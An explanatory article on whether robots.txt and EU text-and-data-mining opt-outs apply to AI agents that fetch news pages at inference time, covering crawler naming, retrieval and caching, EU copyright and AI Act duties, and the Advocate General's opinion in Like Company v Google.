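# Should machine-readable opt-outs govern what AI agents do at inference time?

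## How websites refuse automated use and how AI agents read pages

A machine-readable opt-out is a statement that software can read, in which the owner of a work or web page refuses some use of it. The most common one on the web is robots.txt, a text file that lists the parts of a site that automated visitors should leave alone. It dates from 1994, when its designers were worried about robots that followed links from page to page across the web. Since 2023, many publishers have also used it to refuse the collection of their pages for training AI models. Training is the computation that sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it produces.

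AI systems now also read web pages at inference, when a trained model produces an output. For example, when someone asks a chatbot whether the town swimming pool is closing, software requests a newspaper's page, reduces it to plain text and gives the text to the model, all within seconds. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026), a study that measured how AI search services handle the pages they request, reports that fetches of this kind grew more than fifteenfold during 2025 on the network of Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites.

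People disagree about whether the older signals should bind AI agents that read pages, largely because these agents resemble both crawlers and browsers. Like the crawlers that publishers wanted to keep out, an agent is automated and run by a company, and few of the people who see its answer go on to visit the page. But it requests the page because one person wanted to know something, as a browser does, and browsers do not consult robots.txt. A separate difficulty is that many publishers have refused "training", and a model that reads an article to answer a question is not training on it.

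### The robots.txt file

Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019) recounts that Martijn Koster, a webmaster, devised the convention after crawlers overwhelmed his site. Crawlers are programs that visit pages on their own schedule to build an index or a dataset. In February 1994, Koster offered his idea to a mailing list of web developers as "a partial solution to problems caused by robots" (Koster, *Important*, 1994). By July, when he presented a revised version (Koster, *ANNOUNCE*, 1994), most robots then in operation either used it or had promised to.

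The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994), which most robot authors had agreed on that June, cites practical problems with robots that overloaded servers with rapid requests, entered endless virtual directories, or triggered scripts with side effects, such as casting votes. It does not address what a robot's owner may do with a page after retrieving it, and it warns that the convention is "not enforced by anybody".

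Robots.txt went 28 years without being adopted by a standards body. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published a formal version in September 2022 as RFC 9309. *AI Bots and Robots.txt* reports that by July 2025 about 94 per cent of the nearly 13 million sites in one web survey had a robots.txt file.

A local newspaper that wanted to stay out of AI training might publish this file at the top level of its site:

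```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ClaudeBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
```

OpenAI and Anthropic collect training material with the crawlers GPTBot and ClaudeBot, respectively. In a robots.txt file, each block of User-agent lines forms a group with the rules beneath it. *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (RFC 9309), by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, sets out which group a crawler should obey. The crawler first looks for a group with its own name, ignoring case, and obeys that group if it finds one. Otherwise, it obeys the group marked with an asterisk. If the file has neither, no rules apply to the crawler.

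The asterisk group is a fallback, so its rules don't apply to a crawler that has its own group. If the newspaper wanted to welcome OpenAI's search crawler and gave it a group containing only `Allow: /`, that crawler would also be allowed to fetch the drafts.

Next the crawler compares the path it plans to fetch with the rules in its group, starting from the first character, and the longest matching rule applies. For `/news/pool-closure`, only `Disallow: /` matches, so GPTBot should not fetch the page. For `/press/logo.png`, `Allow: /press/` also matches, and it overrides `Disallow: /` because its path is seven characters long rather than one. If an Allow and a Disallow rule tie, the Allow rule should apply, and a crawler may fetch any path that matches no rule. A crawler that the file does not name may therefore fetch the pool article, since the only rule for such crawlers covers `/drafts/`.

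The standard also allows a crawler to fetch anything on a site if the server replies that it has no robots.txt file. If the server instead returns an error in the 500 range, the crawler must treat the entire site as closed. Crawlers may keep a copy of the file but should not normally rely on one older than 24 hours, so a change to the file can take a day to take effect.

These "musts" bind only the operators who choose to conform. "These rules are not a form of access authorization," Koster and colleagues write, and they tell site owners who need real protection to use something like a password. Some site owners still overlook a further warning, that anyone can read the public file to find the pages it asks crawlers to avoid.

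### Why one company runs several bots

A robots.txt rule can specify a crawler's name and a path, but not a purpose. A company that collects pages for more than one purpose therefore has to publish a separate crawler name for each if it wants to let site owners accept one and refuse another. OpenAI and Anthropic divide their crawlers in nearly the same way.

| Purpose | OpenAI's name | Anthropic's name |
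|---|---|---|
| Collecting pages for training | GPTBot | ClaudeBot |
| Building or improving a search index | OAI-SearchBot | Claude-SearchBot |
| Fetching a page that a user's question calls for | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User |

The bottom row lists user-triggered fetchers, programs that request a page in response to a person's question or instruction. Anthropic applies robots.txt to Claude-User, while OpenAI says robots.txt rules "may not apply" to visits that a user initiated.

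Publishers often refuse training while leaving search open. FT Strategies' *Robots.txt as strategic intent* examined the robots.txt files of 70 large publishers and found that 39 fully blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, but only 16 fully blocked OAI-SearchBot, its search crawler.

But a site owner who sorts purposes by name must know every name, and new ones keep appearing. In the excerpt reproduced in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, the health site Healthline's file repeats the same two-line refusal for six names. In April 2025, Krishnan and Nottingham, who have both long worked on internet standards, described the situation as "a confusing array of non-standard signals".

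Different crawler names do not always mean separate visits. If a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may crawl it once and use the result for both training and search. In that case, the names indicate how the page is used more than which crawler visited it.

### From page to answer

The newspaper's article about the swimming pool can reach an AI model by more than one route, and these differ in where copies are made and whether the model itself changes.

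On the training route, a crawler requests the article and the developer stores what comes back. Software then cleans and filters the stored pages and copies the remaining ones into a training set. During training, the model predicts the text piece by piece, and after each batch of predictions the training software adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. No other step on any of the routes changes the weights. The trained model doesn't contain a file of the article, although models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training text.

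Retrieval means finding outside text and giving it to a model to use when it answers. Engineers also call this grounding, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Before anyone asks a question, a search crawler fetches the article and the company stores a copy in an index, often cut into passages, or "chunks", so that the system can later pull out only the relevant paragraphs. When a question arrives, the system searches the index and may use only what it finds there, or it may also send a fetcher to the newspaper's server for the live page. An outsider cannot always tell which it did. Chen and colleagues note, citing Google's documentation, that Google's tool for reading web addresses uses a cached copy if Google has indexed the page and fetches the page live if it has not.

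AI models rarely receive a page exactly as the server sends it. Chen and colleagues tested this by planting unguessable codes at different places in pages they controlled, asking AI services about those pages, and checking which codes appeared in the answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI never returned codes that a page added by running JavaScript, or codes written directly inside a script block. The second result suggests that script blocks are discarded when the page is converted to text, though the team could infer this only from the answers. OpenAI's fetcher downloaded Markdown, XML, CSV and Word files and then rejected them as unsupported, and xAI's used only the first half megabyte of a long page. If a publisher put a statement about permitted uses in a discarded part of a page, the model would presumably not receive it.

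The software then adds the remaining text to the model's input, along with the user's question. The model computes an answer from this input without changing its weights, which is called in-context processing. Once the software clears the input, the model retains nothing of the article, but the answer may still contain some of it if it quotes the article or follows it closely.

The software around the model may also keep the page. Chen and colleagues asked a service a question that made it fetch a page, then used a different account to ask about a different code on the same page. If the second answer was correct and the server's log showed no new request, the service had stored the page itself and was sharing it between customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI did this through their programming interfaces in every completed trial. Google's Gemini fetched the page again each time. OpenAI's answers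 began to reflect changes to a page after about half an hour, while Anthropic and xAI could keep giving the old version for a day or more. The tests used two new domains owned by the team, so services might treat an established news site differently. Where services do share pages this way, the newspaper's log can show one request for any number of answers.

### Five cases on one article

The disagreements are easier to follow with one fixed example. Suppose the newspaper has published the pool article, free for anyone to read, under the robots.txt file above. It refuses the two training crawlers and asks everyone else only to stay out of its drafts. AI systems can encounter the article in five ways.

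1. In the training crawl, GPTBot comes to collect the article for a training set. The file names GPTBot and refuses it. If the crawl went ahead and the article survived filtering, it would contribute to a change in a model's weights.

2. In the answer index, OAI-SearchBot visits on its own schedule and OpenAI stores the article, so that ChatGPT can draw on it and link to it when a relevant question comes. The copy may serve many people. No weights change, and the file does not mention this crawler by name.

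3. In the live fetch, a resident asks ChatGPT whether the pool is closing, and ChatGPT-User requests the article there and then. One person's question has caused one visit, though the copy may outlast the conversation.

4. With the supplied document, the resident has the article open in an ordinary browser, copies the text and pastes it into a chatbot with a request for a summary. An uploaded PDF would do equally well. The AI company sends no request to the newspaper, so none of its software has any occasion to look at robots.txt, and pasted text may arrive with no trace of where it came from. The company may keep the text in the user's conversation history. The weights stay the same, unless the company later trains on its users' conversations.

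5. In logged-in browsing, a subscriber tells a browsing agent, an AI system that operates a web browser for her, to go through the week's local news and pick out whatever affects her street. The agent opens the pool article from inside her account. It could also post a comment or cancel her subscription.

In the last case, agents do more than read. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (2025) points out that browser agents can reach the passwords, email and financial accounts that a browser holds. They also act with their user's authority. Amazon has sued Perplexity, which makes an AI browser called Comet. In the complaint, quoted by the blog Educated Guesswork, Amazon objects that such tools operate inside password-protected customer accounts and demands that they identify themselves. Anthropic also hosts browsers that its Claude models use to complete tasks for people, so the browser need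 not run on the subscriber's own computer. It lists the agent for these browsers separately from its three bots.

### Asking and blocking, fetching and using

The newspaper's file is a preference signal. It states what the newspaper wants and relies on the crawler's operator to comply. An access control is a technical barrier that stops a request whatever the operator intends, such as a login, a paywall, or a server setting that blocks certain visitors. OpenAI treats the two as separate layers. It advises advertisers whose sites its crawlers cannot reach to check robots.txt first, which its crawlers obey, and then the site's bot protection, which can block them even when robots.txt allows them.

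Site owners can turn a preference into a barrier. PPC Land's *Czech publishers get new robots.txt shield against AI scrapers* describes Robotcop, a service Cloudflare launched in December 2024 that converts a robots.txt file into firewall rules. Krishnan and Nottingham saw publishers turning to barriers because they had lost confidence that AI companies would follow their stated preferences. But Anthropic cautions that blocking its network addresses also prevents its bots from reading the robots.txt file, and so may not secure a lasting opt-out. A barrier also has to tell visitors apart. A subscriber login would not have stopped the agent in the fifth case from reading the newspaper's pool article, because the subscriber's account was already open.

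A rule about fetching differs from a rule about use. `Disallow: /` is a request that a named crawler not fetch a site's pages, while "Do not train on this" applies to any copy, however someone obtained it. The companies that run GPTBot and ClaudeBot have announced that they will also treat a block on their crawlers as a refusal of training. But the block applies only at the newspaper's address, so if another website reprints the pool article, that site's robots.txt file governs the reprint.

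Newer proposals separate permission to collect material from permission to use it. IETF's *AI Preference Attachment* (2025), a draft standard, keeps Allow and Disallow for what a crawler may collect and adds a Content-Usage line for how the material may be used afterwards. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a training opt-out on 30 October 2026 that keeps the existing robots.txt syntax but puts the name of a use, `__usage_ai-training`, where a crawler's name would go, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*. The asterisk in a general group never matches this name, according to Sasson (2026) in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, so a site would have to write a separate group for it.

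Rules about use are harder for a publisher to check than rules about fetching. The server's log records a request from a crawler that ignores a fetching rule, and the publisher can identify the crawler if it uses its real name, but the log doesn't record what a company does with a page it already holds. In the fourth case, the log records only a resident's visit to the local paper's site.

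## Whether the European text-and-data-mining opt-out covers retrieval

A robots.txt file is not legally binding by itself, but a publisher's opt-out can have legal force in the European Union. Directive 2019/790, the EU's 2019 copyright reform, allows software to copy protected works for analysis unless the rightsholder has opted out. Its text-and-data-mining provisions mention neither training nor retrieval. The European Commission applies them to training. It is much less clear whether they apply when ChatGPT fetches a newspaper article to answer a user's question, and publishers may be better off if they do not.

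### What the Directive permits

The Directive calls this kind of automated analysis text and data mining (TDM). Article 2(2) defines it as "any automated analytical technique" for examining digital text and data to produce information, and gives patterns, trends and correlations as examples of such information (quoted in Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the EU's Court of Justice, wrote the opinion for Like Company v Google, a pending case about news articles in chatbot answers.

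The permission is in Article 4, which the web standards body W3C reprints in *Useful extracts from the EU CDSM Directive*. Article 4(1) requires member states to provide an exception to copyright and to several related rights, including press publishers' right over online uses of their publications. The exception lets anyone, commercial or not, make "reproductions and extractions" of lawfully accessible works for TDM. Article 4(2) lets them keep the copies for as long as TDM requires.

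Article 4(3) contains the opt-out, or rights reservation. The exception applies only if the rightsholder has not "expressly reserved" the use "in an appropriate manner", and the article gives machine-readable means as an example for content that is publicly available online. Recital 18, one of the explanatory passages that open the law, is stricter and treats machine-readable means as the only appropriate way to reserve rights in such content. It also counts a website's terms and conditions among those means, which is odd because lawyers write terms in ordinary prose for people to read. Courts have since had to decide whether such prose is enough to reserve rights.

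Article 3 gives research organisations and cultural heritage institutions a separate exception for scientific research, with no opt-out. If retrieval counted as TDM, a university could run an AI research assistant over any article its staff can lawfully read, even if the publisher's robots.txt file disallowed it.

### What a reservation changes

Copyright forbids some acts without permission, chiefly reproduction. Article 4 lifts that prohibition for text and data mining, and a reservation under Article 4(3) only restores it. A reservation therefore has no effect where copyright never restricted the act or where another exception allows it.

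Copyright does not restrict facts, such as the date a swimming pool closes, and Recital 9 confirms that mining "mere facts or data" needs no authorisation. But to extract a fact, software usually has to copy the article that reports it, and EU law defines reproduction to include temporary copies in any form.

The most relevant other exception is Article 5(1) of Directive 2001/29, an earlier copyright law, which permits certain temporary copies. The 2019 Directive leaves that exception intact, so a publisher cannot opt out of it. Its Recital 9 confirms that the exception still applies to TDM that needs only such copies. Retrieval that makes only such copies could therefore count as TDM without being subject to an opt-out.

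If OpenAI's software copies the pool article while producing an answer, the effect of the newspaper's opt-out depends on how the law classifies that copy.

| Status of the copy | Newspaper has not reserved its rights | Newspaper has validly reserved its rights |
|---|---|---|
| A temporary copy within Article 5(1) | Free | Free |
| Made for TDM, and beyond Article 5(1) | Free | Needs permission |
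| Not made for TDM, and no other exception applies | Needs permission | Needs permission |

The opt-out makes a difference only in the middle row. Recital 18 makes the same point about the bottom row, stating that a TDM reservation should not affect "other uses".

### The argument that retrieval is mining

The case for putting retrieval in the middle row runs as follows.

1. To answer from an article, a service copies it, at least into memory and often into an index or a cache.
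2. Software analyses the copy automatically. A search system scores passages for their relevance to the question, and a model computes an answer from the best ones.
3. The analysis generates information, such as the date on which the pool closes.
4. The service therefore made the copy for TDM as Article 2(2) defines it, and Article 4 allows the copy unless the publisher has reserved its rights.
5. If the publisher has reserved them, the service needs permission for every copy that no other exception covers.

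Few lawyers would dispute the first premise. The European Copyright Society's *Copyright and Generative AI* (2025), an opinion by a group of copyright scholars, notes that EU lawmakers chose to treat even a fleeting technical copy as a reproduction, although some of its signatories dislike that choice.

The second and third premises rest on the breadth of the definition, which covers "any" technique and leaves open what information the technique may produce. The society relies on that breadth to argue that the exception covers training generative models, though it acknowledges that lawmakers in 2019 could not fully have anticipated such models. It is awkward to read the definition broadly for training but narrowly when software analyses text to answer a question.

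Google made a version of this argument in Like Company. *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio, 2026) reports that Google argued that even if its chatbot had reproduced the publisher's articles, either the TDM exception or the temporary-copy exception covered the reproduction. A developer that relies on Article 4 must also meet its condition, so a valid reservation would defeat that defence.

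The argument that retrieval counts as text and data mining (TDM) is weakest on the purpose of the copying. Recital 8 describes TDM as the processing of "large amounts of information with a view to gaining new knowledge". A resident who asks an agent about the pool gets a paraphrase of the reporter's story, and the analysis reveals no pattern that a reader of the story would have missed. But Article 2(2) sets no minimum volume and does not require the information to be new, and a recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it.

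Retrieval may involve several acts that should be classified separately. When a company builds an answer index, its software processes passages from a very large number of pages to compare them with later questions, which looks like mining in the ordinary sense. Rewriting one article for one reader looks much less like mining. A court could hold that OAI-SearchBot's copy of the pool article served TDM but that the copy in the model's input did not. Even the index fits Article 4(2) poorly, because that provision lets a miner keep copies for as long as the mining requires, and mining for an index that exists to answer questions has no end point.

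### If retrieval is not mining

The European Copyright Society takes the opposite view, that the TDM exceptions do not apply to any stage after training, including "the generation of outputs by an AI model or system". It points out that the exceptions cover only reproduction and extraction, and so cannot license anyone to communicate the results to the public. This argument is persuasive for the answer that appears on the resident's screen, but it is much less relevant to the copies a service makes before it answers, because those are reproductions, which Article 4 covers.

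In a later comment on Like Company, the society observes that retrieval generally uses data outside "the learning process". This is technically accurate, since retrieval does not change a model's weights. But Article 2(2) does not mention learning. A linguist who uses a simple script to count words in old newspapers is mining text, even though the script does not learn.

*Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* challenges the exception on another ground, the three-step test. The test allows a copyright exception only in special cases, and only if it neither conflicts with the normal exploitation of a work nor unreasonably prejudices the rightsholder. The paper argues that AI outputs can replace the originals, so the TDM exception is a poor fit for generative uses. The society disagrees about how to apply the test, holding that harm from outputs is legally irrelevant to Article 4,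 which concerns only the mining. That reasoning works for training, where years may separate the copy from any particular output. The three-step objection is stronger against a live fetch, because the service makes the copy to produce an answer, which seconds later may spare the resident a visit to the newspaper's site.

Szpunar's opinion weakly supports opponents of the mining view. He examines the TDM exception at length when discussing training, but it does not appear in any of his headings on retrieval.

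Publishers are sometimes better off if their opt-out does not cover retrieval. If retrieval is not TDM, and no other exception applies, the service needs permission whether or not the newspaper has opted out. The newspaper does not have to track the names of new crawlers or make sure its terms are machine-readable. If another site reprints the pool article under a permissive robots.txt file, that file does not affect the newspaper's rights in the reprint. Article 4, by contrast, permits TDM unless the publisher opts out, so a publisher who argues that its opt-out covers retrieval concedes that retrieval needed no permission before the opt-out.

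Google also argued, without relying on Article 4, that a publisher who puts articles online for free has implicitly agreed to their use in chatbot answers. Szpunar rejected this argument, according to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026).

A general requirement of permission would disrupt developers and many small sites far more than an opt-out would. A fetcher would need a licence or some other legal basis for every protected page, including pages whose owners would be glad to appear in an answer but have never thought about licensing. Publishers might also have to enforce their right in court, against companies whose copying they cannot see. This all assumes that no other exception applies, which is doubtful for some kinds of retrieval.

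### Copies that last only moments

To meet the conditions of Article 5(1) of the 2001 Directive, a copy must be transient or incidental, and an integral and essential part of a technological process. Its sole purpose must be to enable either a lawful use or a transmission between third parties by an intermediary, and it must have no independent economic significance.

The leading cases concern a business that resembled retrieval. Infopaq, a Danish company, monitored newspapers for its clients. It scanned articles, converted the scans to text, searched the text for keywords, and stored each keyword with the five words on either side. In 2009 the Court of Justice held that even these eleven-word extracts could be reproductions. It also held that a copy is transient only if the process deletes it automatically once it has served its purpose. Infopaq's printouts did not qualify because they lasted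 until someone threw them away. But in 2012 the court accepted that the earlier steps could qualify if they helped staff write summaries that the law did not restrict. In 2014, in a case between British public relations firms and newspaper publishers, it held that the exception covers the copies a browser makes on screen and in its cache when someone reads a web page.

The copy of the pool article in a model's input is a good candidate for the exception, provided the software clears it automatically after the answer. It is harder to say whether the copy enables a "lawful use", because that depends on the answer. If the chatbot reports only that the pool closes in March, it has passed on a fact, which copyright does not protect. If it follows the reporter's sentences closely, it may have infringed the newspaper's rights, in which case the exception would not cover the copy. The service has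 to decide whether to request the page before the chatbot has written the answer.

A shared cache, like those Chen and colleagues found at three companies, is harder to defend. When a copy made for one user's question then serves other users without a new request to the newspaper, it begins to have economic value of its own. A copy in a standing answer index, which a company keeps to answer questions nobody has asked yet, can hardly be transient.

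The legal effect of an opt-out may thus depend on engineering choices that a publisher cannot see. Even where a publisher has opted out, a system may be allowed to fetch an article live if it keeps no copy, but may need permission to store the same article in an index. Szpunar also makes the status of these technical copies depend on how the chatbot got to the article and how recognisably its answer reuses the wording. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) notes that his view does not bind the judges, who have only begun to deliberate.

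### What counts as a valid reservation

Even if a court puts retrieval in the middle row of the table, the newspaper still needs a valid opt-out. Rightsholders have lost on this point in both Germany and the Netherlands.

In the German case, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that compiles datasets of links to images and their descriptions, which developers use to train image models. LAION had downloaded one of his pictures from a stock-photo site to check that the picture matched its description. The site's terms, written in ordinary English, prohibited automated downloading. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim under the research exception, so it did not need to rule on the opt-out. It nevertheless suggested that an opt-out in ordinary language might be machine-readable, now that AI can understand such language.

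The Hamburg Higher Regional Court upheld the result in December 2025 but took a stricter view of the opt-out, holding that the site's terms were not machine-readable by the standards of 2021, when LAION made the copy. It allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. González Otero's *AI and copyright* describes the resulting debate as a move from "machine-readable" to "machine-actionable", meaning that software may need to be able to act on a statement as well as parse it.

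Szpunar's test likewise depends on what current technology can do. According to the trade site KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), he accepts robots.txt as a reservation, along with Google-Extended, a name sites can put in robots.txt to refuse some of Google's AI uses. He thinks terms of use may also suffice if current crawlers can reliably interpret them.

A test tied to current technology should favour publishers more in retrieval than it did in the LAION case. Live fetches happen today, so a developer cannot cite the limits of 2021 software, and the system that reads the article plainly understands English. But a fetcher normally requests only the article, so the model does not receive a reservation placed on a separate terms page.

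The Dutch case is closer to the newspaper's situation. DPG Media and other publishers sued HowardsHome, a media-monitoring company that collected their online news. The publishers had disallowed certain AI bots by name in their robots.txt files. In October 2024 the Amsterdam District Court, a court of first instance, held that this was not a valid reservation against HowardsHome, because the files did not name its software. By that reasoning, the newspaper has not reserved its rights against OpenAI's search crawler, because its file does not name that crawler. It would have to name OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User as well, or disallow all crawlers in the asterisk group.

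The European Copyright Society lists other unsettled parts of the test: who may make a reservation, whether it must come before the mining, and whether it belongs where a work is stored or should attach to the work itself. Timing matters less for retrieval than for training. A newspaper that opts out after a model has finished training is too late for that model. But each live fetch is a new act of copying, so a reservation the newspaper publishes on Monday can apply to a fetch on Tuesday.

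### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

Article 53(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act adds a public-law duty for providers that place general-purpose AI models, such as the large models behind chatbots, on the EU market. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) states that these providers must adopt a policy to comply with EU copyright law and, in particular, to identify and comply with reservations under Article 4(3), using state-of-the-art technologies where necessary. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, enforces the duty, and the Commission says its enforcement powers begin in August 2026. According to the European Copyright Society, fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, but the Act gives rightsholders no claim of their own.

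Article 53 places the duty on the model's provider, which in retrieval may not be the company that fetches the page. If a start-up builds a local-news assistant on OpenAI's model and runs its own fetcher, the start-up requests the pool article, but the duty falls on OpenAI. The society notes a similar gap in training, where groups such as LAION and Common Crawl collect or prepare data without providing a model.

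The AI Act's copyright duties don't settle whether the opt-out covers retrieval, even for a company that both develops models and runs retrieval. The specific duty is to respect reservations under Article 4(3) of the Copyright Directive, so it extends to retrieval only if retrieval is text and data mining (TDM). The general duty to have a copyright policy is wider, but it only requires following copyright law, so whether it covers retrieval depends on the same question. Recital 105 of the AI Act says developers may use TDM techniques for "the retrieval and analysis" of content, but that passage is about gathering material to develop and train models. Recital 106, which extends the duty to work done outside the EU, refers to the copyright-relevant acts "underpinning the training" of a model.

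The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, was published on 10 July 2025, according to the European Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026). In Measure 1.3, quoted in slides for a W3C (2025) meeting, signatories promise to use crawlers that "read and follow instructions" in robots.txt, and to comply with "other appropriate machine-readable protocols". Robots.txt is the only protocol named in the measure. Other protocols qualify if a standards organisation has adopted them, or if they are state of the art, widely used and generally agreed on through an EU-level process.

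Measure 1.3 covers crawlers that collect data for text and data mining (TDM) and for training the signatory's models. Because "and" joins the two purposes, the promise is hard to extend to a fetcher that a finished product sends out to answer a question, even if retrieval is TDM. OpenAI has signed the Code but does not commit ChatGPT-User to following robots.txt, which is consistent as long as the promise covers only training. Another measure in the Code, on reducing the risk of infringing outputs, does apply to deployed products, but it concerns what an answer contains and not whether the publisher had opted out.

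### The search for an agreed list of protocols

The Commission consulted stakeholders from 1 December 2025 to 23 January 2026 on which protocols other than robots.txt model providers should recognise (CADE, *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols*). According to the questionnaire, reproduced in the advocacy group Open Future's (2026) response, the Commission would compile a first list from the replies and from a 2025 study by the EU's intellectual property office, the EUIPO. That study dealt with opt-outs mainly in relation to gathering training data, judging from the law firm CMS's summary, *EUIPO unpacks copyright risks in the age of GenAI*.

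Of the seven candidates, some attach a statement to a website, some embed it in an image or other file, and others rely on a central registry. Bitkom, the German digital industry's trade association, criticised all of them in its response, *TDM opt-out solutions* (2026). It put the use of TDMRep, a protocol developed by French publishers, below 3 per cent, and counted fewer than 50 images signed with the TDM statements of C2PA, a system for recording where a file came from. It objected that platforms often strip out embedded statements, that a signature proves who signed a work but not who owns it, and that looking up each item in a registry is slow. Bitkom's members include most of the large technology companies, which would have to comply with the Commission's choice, but low adoption is still a problem for a list meant to contain widely used protocols.

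The Commission held a workshop on opt-out protocols on 2 June 2026 and published a summary soon afterwards, according to *European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop* (2026) by CEPIC, the picture agencies' association. De Champris (2026) writes in *Copyright & AI*, on a technology industry blog, that participants of all kinds disagreed and that the Commission postponed a second workshop. He also complains that the Commission shut out technology trade associations. On 19 October, Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) still listed "No agreed standard" among the problems with opt-outs.

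Agreement on a list of opt-out protocols would not have settled much about retrieval. CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We* describes the list's purpose as identifying the protocols that model providers should respect "when crawling the web for training data". After a study quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons found existing opt-outs "frequently fragmented, unevenly implemented", the Commission is also considering a registry that would recognise works by their digital fingerprints. A fingerprint would at least still identify an article when another site reprinted it.

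In its reply to Parliament, the Commission discusses reservations under the heading of AI training and retrieval separately, as one of the problems facing the press. It promises to evaluate whether current legislation can limit the harm when AI answers replace visits to news sites. It is also preparing a review of the 2019 Directive, which will examine the TDM exceptions.

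## Chatbot answers built from news articles: the opinion in Like Company v Google

Like Company v Google (Case C-250/25), the first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice, is mostly about retrieval. A Hungarian publisher complains that Google's Gemini chatbot reuses its news articles to answer questions. Advocate General Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. He thinks chatbots should be free to report the facts in articles they accessed lawfully. But he thinks a provider can infringe a publisher's rights if its chatbot bypasses a barrier such as a paywall, or if an answer retells an article so closely that readers don't need the original.

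The judges may reject this advice, though KIberblick notes that they often follow such opinions. *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*, from the technology regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert, lists the case as under deliberation since the day of the opinion. The Court had not set a date for its judgment when KIberblick reported on the opinion the next day.

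### Dolphins for Lake Balaton

Like Company runs several Hungarian web portals and earns its money from advertisements on them. One of the portals, balatonkornyeke.hu, publishes free articles about Lake Balaton. On 21 July 2023 it reported that Kozsó, a Hungarian singer, wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake.

Somebody later asked Gemini for a summary of the article in Hungarian. Gemini described a special pool on the Tihany peninsula, 25 by 15 metres and 5 metres deep, that would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water. It added that critics feared the dolphins would not adapt. Rijo recounts that none of this was in the article. The figures are also inconsistent, since a pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres.

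The publisher Like Company sued Google in the Budapest Regional Court over answers given between 13 June 2023 and 31 May 2024 by the chatbot Bard, which Google renamed Gemini during that period. *CJEU receives first referral on chatbots and copyright* (2025), a post on the intellectual property blog The IPKat, describes the disputed answers as containing text "partially identical" to text on the publisher's site.

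The publisher relies on the press publishers' right, which Article 15 of the 2019 Directive created, and confirmed at the hearing that it does not claim copyright in its articles. The right lets publishers established in the EU control whether online services reproduce their publications or make them available to the public. A publisher can invoke it without proving that it holds the journalist's copyright. But the right does not cover hyperlinks, very short extracts, or private and non-commercial uses by individual readers. It lasts only two years from the start of the year after publication, after which a newspaper would have to rely on copyright.

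Szpunar had written about this right in July 2025, when he advised the Court on a dispute between Meta and Italy's communications regulator. According to *Advocate General delivers Opinion on fair compensation*, from SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, he described the right as a way to set conditions for using publications and to give publishers a fair share of the revenue. In Like Company, he stresses that the right protects the investment in producing a publication and gives nobody a monopoly on the news, though his earlier description could have led him to a broad reading.

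### The training questions

The Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice four questions, two about training and two about chatbot answers. Szpunar advises the Court to refuse to answer the training questions because they are hypothetical. He finds no evidence that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and he reasons that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, the only kind of use that Article 15 covers.

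He answers them anyway for completeness, but warns in his introduction that some of his views on hypothetical matters are provisional. In his view, training involves copying protected works, but the text-and-data-mining exception generally permits it. The developer must respect opt-outs and have lawful access, which KIberblick explains as a ban on using obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, and on circumventing technical protection. Szpunar does not think the three-step test narrows the exception further, so he disagrees with the scholars who think that test makes the exception a poor fit for generative AI.

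He points publishers who wonder whether a developer respected their opt-out to the summary of training data that the AI Act requires model providers to publish. That summary would not help them trace retrieval, because a chatbot can fetch an article for an answer without the article ever entering a training set.

Before the opinion, the European Copyright Society had urged caution, calling the facts of the reference "murky". It feared that a rash decision would push Europe towards a "licensing economy" in which foreign multinationals rent out AI systems while creators still lack a real say or a fair share. If the Court declines to answer the questions about training, it can leave them for a case with evidence of training.

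The hearing had alarmed Guadamuz (2026), who teaches law at the University of Sussex, for a different reason. *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright* reports that Szpunar suggested a court might have to look at the whole chain of acts, from training to answer, to decide where the damage occurred. Google objected that copyright grants separate rights and that courts must examine each act separately. It also argued that Hungarian law might apply to an answer shown in Hungary but not to training done elsewhere.

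Guadamuz sided with Google. He compared a trained model to a person who reads a copy of a book in one country and then tries to recite or summarise it in another. The recital may reproduce the book, but it is a different act from making the copy. He feared that a court which merged the two acts would treat the statistical patterns in a model's weights as copies of the training texts. He also pointed out that an answer built by retrieval may have no connection to training, because it can summarise the live web much as a search engine does.

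The opinion largely avoids the merger he feared. Szpunar discusses training and retrieval under separate headings and reaches different conclusions about them, but he connects input and output within retrieval.

### Two routes to infringement

Szpunar's analysis treats retrieval, but not training, as an online use of a press publication, so the publishers' right applies to retrieval. Not every answer infringes that right, because it protects an article's form of expression, not its facts. According to the Court of Justice's press release, two factors decide whether the chatbot's use falls within the publisher's right to control reproduction.

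1. Access. The chatbot reached the article unlawfully, in particular by circumventing effective technical measures meant to restrict access to the article or its extraction.
2. Expression. The answer recognisably reuses the article's form of expression, to such an extent that the user no longer needs the original.

KIberblick and Rijo both read the opinion to mean that either is enough. An answer that contains only facts can still involve an infringing copy if the chatbot bypassed a paywall to get them.

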